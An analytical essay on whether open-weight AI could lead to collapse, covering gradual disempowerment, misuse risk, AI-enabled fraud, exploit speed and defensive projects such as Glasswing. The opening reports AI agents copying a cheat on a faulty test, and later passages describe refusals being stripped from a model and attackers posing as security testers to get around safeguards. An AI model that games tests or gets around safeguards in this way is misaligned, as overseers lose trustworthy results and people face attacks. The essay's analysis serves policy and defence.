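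An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but this did not stop cheating from spreading. After seeing a cheat in the shared record, 59 of 172 agents cheated too, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always labelled as having failed review. Warnings worked better. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30 percent after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent if they told the others that the test was faulty. Replacing agents also helped. When the predecessor had seen cheating but passed on only its written notes, the new agent cheated 39 percent of the time, close to the 32 percent for agents whose predecessors had seen none.

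The result also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while the OpenAI models and two open models copied the cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents in a real office would cheat. They are better evidence that testing an agent on its own, even thoroughly, may not show a company how many agents will behave together.

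### Why authority might drift to AI anyway

AI agents have weaknesses today, but people could still lose control to them, because agents are improving quickly and managers may hand over authority before it is wise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how this could happen without a machine rebellion or a sudden jump in ability.

They begin by arguing that companies and states serve people partly because people deliberately control them, as when they vote, strike or boycott a brand. They think a more important reason is that these institutions cannot work without people. Companies need workers, and they need customers, who get most of their money by working. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who cooperate willingly, and that need has pushed governments to educate people and give them rights.

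Suppose, then, that AI becomes cheaper and better than people at almost all of this work. A firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business, and then investors, to one that doesn't. People stop training for work they expect AI to do, so fewer of them could take it back. The winning firms use their extra money to lobby for weaker limits on delegating work to AI. Eventually the state relies on taxes on AI profits and has little reason to listen to its citizens.

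In the milder version of this future, people remain comfortable but no longer control the economy. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to meet basic needs even though their country is rich according to economic statistics.

*Extinction-level capitalism* makes a similar argument about the United States, where income taxes supplied 48 percent of government revenue in 2023 and other payroll taxes 36 percent. Butterick, its author and a lawyer who is suing AI companies, expects people who lose their economic relevance to lose their political relevance too. But the same figures support a more hopeful conclusion. A government that depends on taxing incomes would notice mass unemployment very quickly, and it would have a strong reason to tax AI or slow its adoption while the unemployed could still vote.

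Jedlička (2026) makes a broader form of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes things worse. They leave out organised opposition, conflict and changes of mind, all of which have redirected earlier technologies.

This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that economic winners would use their wealth to influence the state and culture. This shows how resistance could fail, but not that it would fail everywhere, since countries have very different politics. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and he expects the approach of AI to cause serious social conflict.

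The main question is whether people would resist while they still could. Either way, the gradual disempowerment thesis only weakly supports the claim that open-source AI could cause a collapse within a few years. It requires AI that outcompetes people in nearly every role, followed by a long period in which institutions adjust to needing people less. It also applies equally to closed models.

Governments could lose functions to private companies even if they never delegated anything to an AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) argues that slow governments will lose functions to faster private providers, as city taxi regulators did. According to the essay, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and the ride-sharing apps' ratings replaced much of what licensing had done. Courts could lose cases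 in the same way if AI makes lawsuits so cheap to file that judges fall behind and businesses turn to private arbitration by an AI that can rule in an afternoon.

The taxi example gives good reason to expect a loss of public control but little reason to expect collapse, because people in New York could still get across town, often more easily. The process described in the essay also takes much longer than the collapse claim allows. The institutions that the US built in the mid-twentieth century begin to crack in the early 2030s, and Washington becomes mainly a manager of private contracts later in that decade. The process could move faster than that, because open models have not so far fallen further behind closed ones, as the essay predicted they would.

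### Who answers for the decisions

In most legal systems, software cannot own property, sign a contract or stand trial. When Luna fires someone, the legal employer is a company whose owners can replace Luna. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement, but Rama remained responsible for it.

Liability weakens the argument that competition always rewards less oversight. If Opus 5's cartels had been real, the owners of the vending machines could have faced fines for price-fixing, and blaming the agent would not have helped them much in court. A firm that removes the manager who would have stopped such a scheme may well lose more in fines than it saves in salary.

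Officials can still lose real control over decisions they have the formal authority to make. Suppose the city requires an official to approve every contract, and the agent recommends 400 a day. In an eight-hour day, the official has 72 seconds for each, which is too little time to read a bid. If the official also relies on the agent's summary of the bids, the approval provides almost no check on the agent. The law would still treat the official as the decision-maker, and the official would take the blame when a contract went wrong.

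The city could do better by having the official examine 20 randomly chosen contracts a day, for 24 minutes each. That would leave 380 to the agent, but the official would keep the skill of judging bids, which the city would need if it ever wanted to take the job back from the agent.

### What companies have handed over, and what open weights change

Companies mostly report delegating tasks to AI rather than decisions. Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90 percent, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The German software company SAP replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with cheaper open-weight ones. In a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use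 more open-weight AI over the next year. Revolut and SAP changed suppliers, a much smaller step than letting a model decide whom to lend to or hire.

Freelance work also seems to be changing rather than disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies stand to benefit from that conclusion.

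Andon Labs offers agents the most real authority. In September it opened Pion, a platform that lets an agent run a company with access to the company's email, phone and bank account. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. In all of these cases, people could easily take back the power they have given. Andon Labs, for example, could take the shop away from Luna at any time.

Open weights make it cheaper to delegate to AI, which matters most for work that uses a lot of it, such as coding. Price matters less for management. GPT-6 Sol, a closed model, cost $104 in fees to run the vending business for a simulated year, far less than any human manager would charge. Companies that keep human managers are paying for judgement and accountability, which a free model doesn't supply.

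A second change is that no vendor can switch the system off, which can protect an organisation. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones, according to a technology executive quoted by Cybernews. With its own copy of a model, the city's procurement office could test one version, keep using it for years and change hosting companies without changing the agent. The vendor would no longer control the system, but the city would still depend on the agent because its experienced officers retire just as fast whichever model replaces them.

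Local control also makes an AI-run company harder for outsiders to stop, since the state cannot ask a developer to close the account. But the company would still need a bank, a landlord, electricity and suppliers, and a court can give orders to all of them. Luna depends on a credit card in Andon Labs' name and on clerks who can ignore its instructions. An agent that sold only digital services, took payment in cryptocurrency and rented computers under a false name would depend less on people and businesses that could stop it, so having no developer to switch it off would matter much more.

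## Selfish and destructive use when everyone has the same tool

Even an AI-run business that nobody could switch off would begin with a person who wanted something from it. Premise 3 is that the people who use open-weight models selfishly or destructively will be numerous enough to do serious harm.

A destructive user wants to cause harm. For example, someone who hates a hospital might send an agent to shut down its computers, and even one such person can do a great deal of harm. A selfish user usually wants money or saved time, and the harm is a side effect that affects everyone a little. For example, a job applicant might have an agent send out 500 tailored applications a week. One such applicant adds little to employers' work, but if every applicant does it, employers stop reading applications, and even the people with agents find it harder to get a job.

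Economists call a shared resource that people can overuse in this way a commons. The traditional example is a pasture, where each herder gets the full value of an extra cow but shares the loss of grass with all the others. For the job applicants, the shared resource is employers' attention. On the internet, shared resources include the time of volunteers who maintain free software, the capacity of web servers, and readers' trust that a person wrote what they are reading.

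Fraud falls between selfish and destructive use. Scammers want money rather than the victim's misery, but they get it by taking it from the victim. They also need phones, banks and payment apps to keep working, so even a huge increase in fraud would not mean that more people wanted to bring the internet down.

### The many-actors argument

The best-known argument that a few destructive people are enough to cause collapse is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

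Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep such a simple method secret for long or remove the materials from circulation. Bostrom argues that, for any act, however cruel or self-defeating, a small fraction of people would choose it out of ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. If enough people were able to destroy civilisation, some of them would therefore almost certainly want to. He calls those who would do so even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

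The chance that someone tries to do something terrible with a tool rises with the number of people who have it, even if no individual user becomes more dangerous. If N people each have the same small, independent chance p of trying, the chance that nobody tries is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 1 percent with 10,000 users, about 63 percent with a million, and above 99.99 percent with ten million.

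The formula also shows why making people less malicious helps so little. Halving p lowers the chance from 63 to 39 percent with a million users, but only to about 99.3 percent with ten million. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the overall risk from technologies of this kind by 5 or 10 percent.

He leaves open whether a black ball exists. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. A country could lose electricity and payments for months without coming near that threshold.

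### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 63 percent is the chance that at least one of the million users makes an attempt. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance of at least one success is about 1 percent. The formula also doesn't specify a time period. If p is the chance per year, the chance of at least one attempt within five years is above 99 percent, so a low chance in one year can become a high one over a longer period.

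Giving every user the same p is also unrealistic. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists six ways attackers differ: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Suppose that only one user in a hundred has enough of these to carry out an attack, and that these users are no more malicious than the rest. Then only 10,000 people are capable of an attack, and the chance of a serious attempt falls back to about 1 percent. AI agents raise that chance again because they supply the technical skill that some users lack.

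*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that misuse of the strongest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors because these models are hard to run and retrain. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that conclusion. But the framework also points out that one person who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered version with many users, who then don't need the expertise to remove them.

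Users also influence one another. Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would give other people the idea. Suppose a million users still make one attempt on average, but attempts always come in waves of ten. The chance that anyone makes an attempt falls to about 10 percent, but if a wave does come, a country that could have coped with one attack has to deal with ten at once.

Deterrence works on people who have something to lose, including most extortionists and thieves. Bostrom points out that it fails against the apocalyptic residual even if the police are certain to catch every attacker. He therefore thinks a really dangerous technology would require surveillance strict enough to stop people before they act. He imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone around the neck, at about $140 per person per year, and says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known.

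Whether anything so drastic could be justified depends on how much damage one success does. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably be gone within a few years if it were a germ that kills billions after a single release. Biological misuse is therefore a different kind of danger from hacking, where an attack on one hospital usually leaves the others running.

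For hacking to cause a collapse, many attacks would have to succeed at about the same time. If the expected number of successes is one, the chance of five or more is below 0.4 percent. A collapse would require a much larger number of capable attackers, or a few attackers whose agents could each break into thousands of systems. The second possibility is more worrying because it doesn't require many people to be malicious.

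### Open models on exposed servers

*Silent Brothers* is one of the few studies of how people actually run open-weight models. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked on it with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. For 293 days they scanned for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models. By default, Ollama takes requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

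They found 175,108 exposed computers in 130 countries. About 23,000 of these stayed online persistently and produced most of the activity. Nearly half of all the exposed computers advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code. A criminal who finds one of these machines can have it write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, while the owner pays for the electricity.

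The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, for about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5 percent of those prompts could enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. That is just under 2 percent of all the models they observed. At least 201 computers used a standard prompt with explicit instructions to ignore the model's safeguards.

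These figures measure the opportunity for crime, not crimes committed. The harmful uses ranged from hacking and fraud to violent or gory content, much of which threatens no infrastructure. But the scan probably missed the most serious users, because a competent criminal would not leave a server open for researchers to find. The models were also small, most commonly 8 to 14 billion weights, which is at most a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's size. Models of that size are enough for spam and phishing but are far behind the most advanced models.

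### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the most direct figures on AI-assisted fraud, because it counts what victims reported. It recorded 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That was about 4 percent of the $20.877 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. In these scams, AI lets one criminal hold thousands of conversations that each seem personal. Only 16 of the complaints about ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, mentioned AI.

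The true share is probably higher, since the FBI believes that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This is mostly because so many of the AI-related complaints were about investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. Among investment scams, the average loss was about $145,000 for complaints that mentioned AI and $119,000 overall.

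Companies that sell protection against fraud give more dramatic numbers. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) reports that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as ordinary fraud, a figure from Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency. Even if the figure is right, the difference may be partly because the most professional gangs adopted AI first.

INTERPOL's estimate of $442 billion in worldwide losses comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and covers all scams, not just those that use AI. PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026), whose headline gets that number wrong, also reports that the security company ZeroFox found phishing pages on the free tiers of nine developer platforms and AI app builders had more than quadrupled in two years, to 10,600. Those platforms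 are hosted services that can delete the pages, so the count provides little evidence about open weights.

It isn't clear whether fraud as a whole is growing. The FBI's total for the US rose 26 percent in 2025, but the research firm Javelin found that scam losses fell 45 percent that year, to $10.7 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing*. Javelin attributes the fall to scammers increasingly stealing information to use later. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 adults and estimated losses of $68 billion. That is higher than official totals partly because only 13 percent of victims had told federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency. Another survey put the figure at $37 billion, according to American Banker's *Banks see $68 billion in scam losses Washington misses*.

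Because these totals are so uncertain, any estimate of AI's share is rough. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure for AI, and the Federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's. The $6.3 billion estimate would be right only if victims of AI fraud go unrecorded about as often as other victims. Even the full $148 billion is roughly half a percent of US economic output, which is a heavy cost but one the economy can absorb.

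These figures don't separate open-weight models from closed ones or show how much fraud is still to come. INTERPOL reports that scam centres use hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked and forced to work. A gang that could replace those workers with agents running on its own computers could grow without recruiting anyone, and no AI company could cut off its access.

### Overuse of the open web

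Selfish use can be destructive even when no one involved is a criminal. Bostrom describes an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt that many people.

The technology writer Anil Dash (2026) argues in *Endgame for the Open Web* that something similar is happening to the internet. One of his examples is open-source software, which runs most of the internet's infrastructure and depends largely on unpaid or badly paid maintainers. AI agents now send them a constant stream of code that looks legitimate but often isn't worth having. If ten contributors each spend two minutes getting an agent to write a change, and a maintainer needs half an hour to see that each change is useless, 20 minutes of the contributors' time uses up five hours of the maintainer's.

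Dash also describes the load that bots put on websites by scraping, or copying pages to train AI models or answer users' questions. Websites used to accept search engines' bots because those companies sent them visitors. An AI bot may request pages half a million times for every visitor it sends, so the site's bills rise with little in return. Dash reports that traffic to technology publishers has fallen by more than half, and by more than 90 percent at some.

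As publishers put their work behind passwords and paywalls, machine-made text makes up more of what remains free to read. Open weights make this harder to fix. The developer of a closed model can add a hidden label to everything the model produces, but as Tse and colleagues explain, anyone running an open-weight model can remove it.

Dash's essay is a call to action, and he is involved with several of the organisations he asks readers to support. It gives striking cases but doesn't measure the whole web, so it is a better guide to the kinds of damage than to their size. Most of the scrapers he blames belong to large AI companies, and they would put the same load on websites if nobody had ever released an open-weight model.

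### What filters, fees and identity checks have done

Unlike a pasture or the atmosphere, most shared resources on the internet have somebody in charge who can restrict access. According to Dash, dozens of popular open-source projects have limited or refused code from new contributors. This protects the maintainers but closes off one of the best ways for new programmers to establish a reputation. Some publishers that wanted to keep out AI bots have blocked the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of pages that later disappear.

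Filters are less drastic. Email has carried enormous amounts of spam for decades and still works, because providers remove most of it before anyone sees it. But filters have to improve as the volume grows. If a filter stops 99 percent of junk and the volume rises a hundredfold, people receive as much junk as they would have received at the original volume with no filter.

The companies that run the filters also don't always want them to be strict. The Consumer Federation of America cites a Reuters report on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta had projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

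A small fee can stop mass use while hardly affecting anyone else. At ten cents per submission, a person who sends 20 pays $2, and a bot operator who sends a million pays $100,000. Paywalls are the most widespread kind of fee, and they shut out both bots and readers who can't pay.

Identity checks that rely on a face or voice are becoming less reliable because AI is good at imitating people. INTERPOL reports that criminals can buy kits with a video avatar, a cloned voice and fake biometric data, and that ten seconds of recorded speech is enough to clone a voice convincingly. Javelin counted 5.4 million victims of fraudulent new accounts in 2025, up 31 percent in a year. A record of good work over several years is still hard to fake, which favours people who already have one.

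These defences are making the internet less open and more expensive to use, but they also keep it working. They do less to protect maintainers' time. A volunteer who spends every evening rejecting machine-made code has less time to fix security flaws, and an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw.

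## Whether AI-assisted attacks are outrunning defence

A flaw does harm only if an attacker exploits it before defenders fix it. Premise 4 starts from the claim that attackers with AI will do this so often that defenders cannot keep up.

Before a software flaw is closed, someone has to find it, the developer has to write a fix, and users have to install it. An attacker may write an exploit at any point in this process. AI can greatly speed up finding, fixing and exploiting flaws. It helps less with installing fixes, which often depends on when a hospital, for example, can do without a machine for a while.

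Most attacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Defence against these attacks depends mainly on how fast users install fixes. The attacks that get the most publicity instead use zero-days, flaws that the developer doesn't yet know about.

### The patch gap

Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it.

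Suppose that every 14 days, half of the machines that still need a fix install it. The share still exposed t days after the fix is released is 2^(−t/14). If attackers take 30 days from the release to write an exploit, about 23 percent of the machines are still exposed, compared with about 91 percent if they take two days.

The faster exploit also has longer to do damage. Averaged over all machines, the time between the exploit's arrival and the update is 4.6 days for the slower exploit and 18.3 days for the faster one. To bring the share of machines still exposed when a two-day exploit arrives back down to 23 percent, half of the remaining machines would have to update every 22 hours instead of every 14 days.

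Some machines never get the fix. If 10 percent are never patched, they will still be exposed a year later, however long attackers took to develop the exploit. AI mainly makes these machines cheaper to attack.

Attackers may need even less than two days. Google's M-Trends 2026 report describes attackers exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, according to Digital Today (2026). They exploited a flaw in another program, Marimo, in less than ten hours.

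Anthropic's researchers tested how much a strong model can speed up turning security fixes into attacks. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, all published after its training data ended. Axios reports that the model produced its first demonstration of an attack within 31 minutes. It crashed the system using 18 of the 21 flaws and wrote eight full exploits, the slowest in 5.7 hours. Anthropic notes that this work used to depend on scarce experts who could reverse-engineer a compiled program, because Windows' source code is not public.

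Companies often have good reasons to delay security updates. A faulty update can crash the systems it was meant to protect, so security teams test updates first, and many updates require downtime. A factory that stops for an update loses production, even though the attack it is guarding against might never come. Waiting made more sense when attackers took a month to develop an exploit.

### The argument that attackers are gaining

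The most complete argument that AI-assisted attacks are outrunning defence is jyn's essay. It appeared about a week after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a compact version of GLM-5.3.

Z.ai's own service refuses criminal requests, but a group called DealignAI removed the refusals from a downloaded copy of the model. The group reports that the altered version refused none of the harmful requests in a standard test.

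On a graphics card that costs about $6,000, the model generates around 20 tokens per second, so someone with ordinary savings can run it day and night. That comes to about 1.7 million tokens a day, which is enough to keep working on a few targets. An attacker would need to rent more computers to attack thousands at once.

The third step is the ability to exploit software flaws. On CyberGym, where a model has to trigger a known flaw using a description of it and the program's source code, the full-size GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6 percent. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, Sol 78.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 100 percent. jyn had no scores for Flash and assumed it would do about as well as the full-size model or slightly worse.

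jyn concludes from these steps that attacks can now run in a loop, with a program trying one target after another with little human involvement. Developers can also use AI to write fixes quickly, but the operators of critical systems cannot install them as quickly. Some equipment needs a technician on site, and some has to be updated in stages to avoid an outage. A fix for Linux does not help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. jyn therefore thinks attackers are improving faster than defenders.

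The weakest step in the argument is from test scores to attacks on the open internet, because an attacker who targets a bank usually has neither the bank's source code nor a description of its flaws. jyn admits that altered models may be worse at attacking and that turning a flaw into an exploit may still take a lot of human help, but expects these limits to be temporary. The ExploitBench scores support that expectation, since OpenAI's best result rose from 78.5 percent with one model to 100 percent with the next.

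The argument about installation is stronger because it doesn't depend on how good any particular model is. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and a utility still installs updates twice a year, the utility will have far more known flaws at any moment.

### The argument that defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. A bank can give a model its own source code, design documents and a copy of its systems to test, while an outsider has to guess at all of these. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source software, because anyone can read the code.

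Defenders can also get the best models first. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. They and Anthropic found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, according to Anthropic's first update on the project. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind on hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, a developer with early access has about half a year to find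 and fix the flaws that those models will be able to find.

Finally, a developer has to fix a flaw only once. The fix then protects everyone who installs it from every attacker who relied on that flaw.

How much the head start helps defenders depends on whether different models find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that AI could find. The developer's model finds 900, and the developer fixes them. An attacker's weaker model can find 300. If all 300 are among the 900, the attacker has none left to exploit. If the 300 are a random selection from the 1,000, about 30 are still unfixed, and the attacker may need only one or two.

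There is some evidence that people searching separately find the same flaws. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found 18 flaws in Anthropic's public records that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). This overlap helps developers who fix flaws quickly, because they remove the ones attackers are most likely to find, but it hurts developers who leave known flaws open. The custom is usually to keep a flaw secret for 90 days or until a fix is ready. jyn thinks an attacker can probably find whatever a defender has found, and so wants shorter periods of secrecy.

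Upgrading encryption will be a hard test of the defenders' head start. In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had found weaknesses in widely used encryption in the preceding months, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI助黑客加速入侵美国机构 FBI促加强防范*. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, withheld the details, and moved their own upgrades forward by years to the first half of 2027. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, they would reach the same level at about the time those upgrades are due. The lag may well be longer for a discovery like this, but organisations that have not started upgrading have little time left.

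### What happened with Firefox

Mozilla's Firefox browser is the best test of both arguments because researchers have used AI both to attack it and to defend it. Hundreds of millions of people use Firefox, its source code is public, and it has a well-staffed security team.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic then asked the model to turn these flaws into attacks. It succeeded with two, after several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000. Both attacks worked only in a test version of Firefox without some of the browser's protections. Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage, but probably not for long.

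Mozilla then built its own system, in which an AI model looks for a flaw in one part of the code and runs a test to prove that the flaw is real. The test made a big difference because earlier AI reports had often been plausible but wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, more than in all of 2025, when they fixed 20 to 30 a month.

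Mythos Preview found 271 security flaws for a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity. One flaw had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which Mozilla says involved long days.

One high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over a computer through Firefox. The browser runs each website's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the program, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla's records show that Mythos tried to escape the sandbox by a method human researchers had used before, but failed because the developers had redesigned that part of the browser.

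Mozilla argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders now have a chance to win "decisively". The industry had long given up on removing every flaw and aimed instead to make attacks so expensive that only organisations with almost unlimited budgets could afford them.

In October, Epoch AI reported a much lower price. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. In the government tests in July, Kimi K3 had not fully exploited any Chrome flaws. The two tests are too different to measure the improvement precisely, but open-weight models could clearly exploit browser flaws by the autumn, which they had seemed unable to do in the summer.

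The Epoch AI result concerns the part of the patch gap before users can install the fix. According to Anthropic, the median time from a Firefox fix appearing in the public code to its release is 19 days. An attacker who needs two days to write an exploit can use it for about 17 days while every user is exposed, even those who install updates within the hour. Six successes don't show how often the method would work on a randomly chosen fix, but an attacker can choose the most promising fixes.

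Mozilla's optimism and Epoch AI's warning are compatible because they concern different flaws. Mozilla is reducing the number of unfixed flaws, and Epoch AI's researchers attacked ones that had just been fixed. In the short run, Mozilla's work makes attacks of that kind easier, since each of its 423 fixes in a month shows attackers where to look. The remedy is to get fixes to users faster. Mozilla controls much of that delay because it can release updates more often and browsers can install most of them without a technician, whereas a water company with 20-year-old pumps can't do the same.

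### A backlog of reported flaws

Most software projects don't have a security team like Mozilla's. Anthropic has also used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes the results in a dashboard and a ledger.

On November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the developers of 680 projects, and the developers had released fixes for 629. Anthropic says human checking causes much of the delay between finding a flaw and reporting it.

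A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much harsher account. Its author, Garrity, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that another 4,866 were with developers but not marked as fixed.

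Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the count of 629 fixes includes every reported flaw for which a developer has released a fix, whether or not the developer replied to Anthropic. The count of 217 covers only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Developers have fixed about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them on the broader count, and about 4 percent on the narrower one. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and ends its post with an advertisement.

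The broader count also shows faster progress. It was 421 in Garrity's September review, so developers released about 200 fixes in roughly two months rather than 15. But at 100 a month, fixing the other 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November would still take more than three years, even if Anthropic never reported another. The pace may pick up, because more than half of the reports were at most about two months old. Serious flaws that developers do fix take about two weeks on average, according to the Indian Express, and some developers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

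Many of the reported flaws may not be worth fixing. Of the flaws that developers had assessed, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the developers gave 51.3 percent one of those ratings. About 3,200 reports went to developers without an outside check, often because the developers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 reports from one batch and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because there are so many.

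VulnCheck also points to 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, and argues that the longer Anthropic waits, the more often somebody else finds the same flaw first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says many reports duplicated other reports from Anthropic itself. That still wastes developers' time, but it doesn't mean outsiders had found all those flaws.

The ledger covers only open-source software. It leaves out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix without announcing them, so it probably makes Glasswing as a whole look less successful than it is. It does show that, now that AI has made flaws easy to find, the list of known but unfixed flaws is growing for software that has few people to maintain it.

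Anyone who stole that list, or rebuilt it with a model of their own, would have thousands of leads. So far, few attackers seem to have used them. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if a defensive project had found the flaws before attackers did.

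### Before and after GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 is a good place to look for signs that open-weight models are tipping the balance towards attackers. Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and considered it risky enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the patch-gap example, two weeks is long enough for half of the machines to install a fix that already exists on the first day, but too short to find many new vulnerabilities and then develop and distribute fixes for them.

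Z.ai presented the release as good for defence. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offered free scans to open-source projects. The weights of GLM-5.3 Flash came out in late August under a licence with almost no restrictions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Reports of AI-assisted attacks then rose. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise since September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is nearly eight times as many per day. On December 5, the FBI warned that since at least October, attackers had been using AI with little human help against infrastructure, government and law enforcement.

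The timing fits the theory that GLM-5.3 caused the rise, but most of the details don't. On November 13, the FBI published an alert about ARTEX, a free program that directs an AI model through the stages of a break-in. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) reports that the developer released ARTEX in July, and attackers were using it by August. ARTEX doesn't include an AI model, so each user connects one.

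Investigators found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice in copies of ARTEX run by attackers, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI says this is because the models are capable and cheap, and don't refuse if the user describes the attack as a security test. Attackers can also connect Z.ai's GLM models to ARTEX, but these were less common. The free program itself may have been the new development, more than any particular model.

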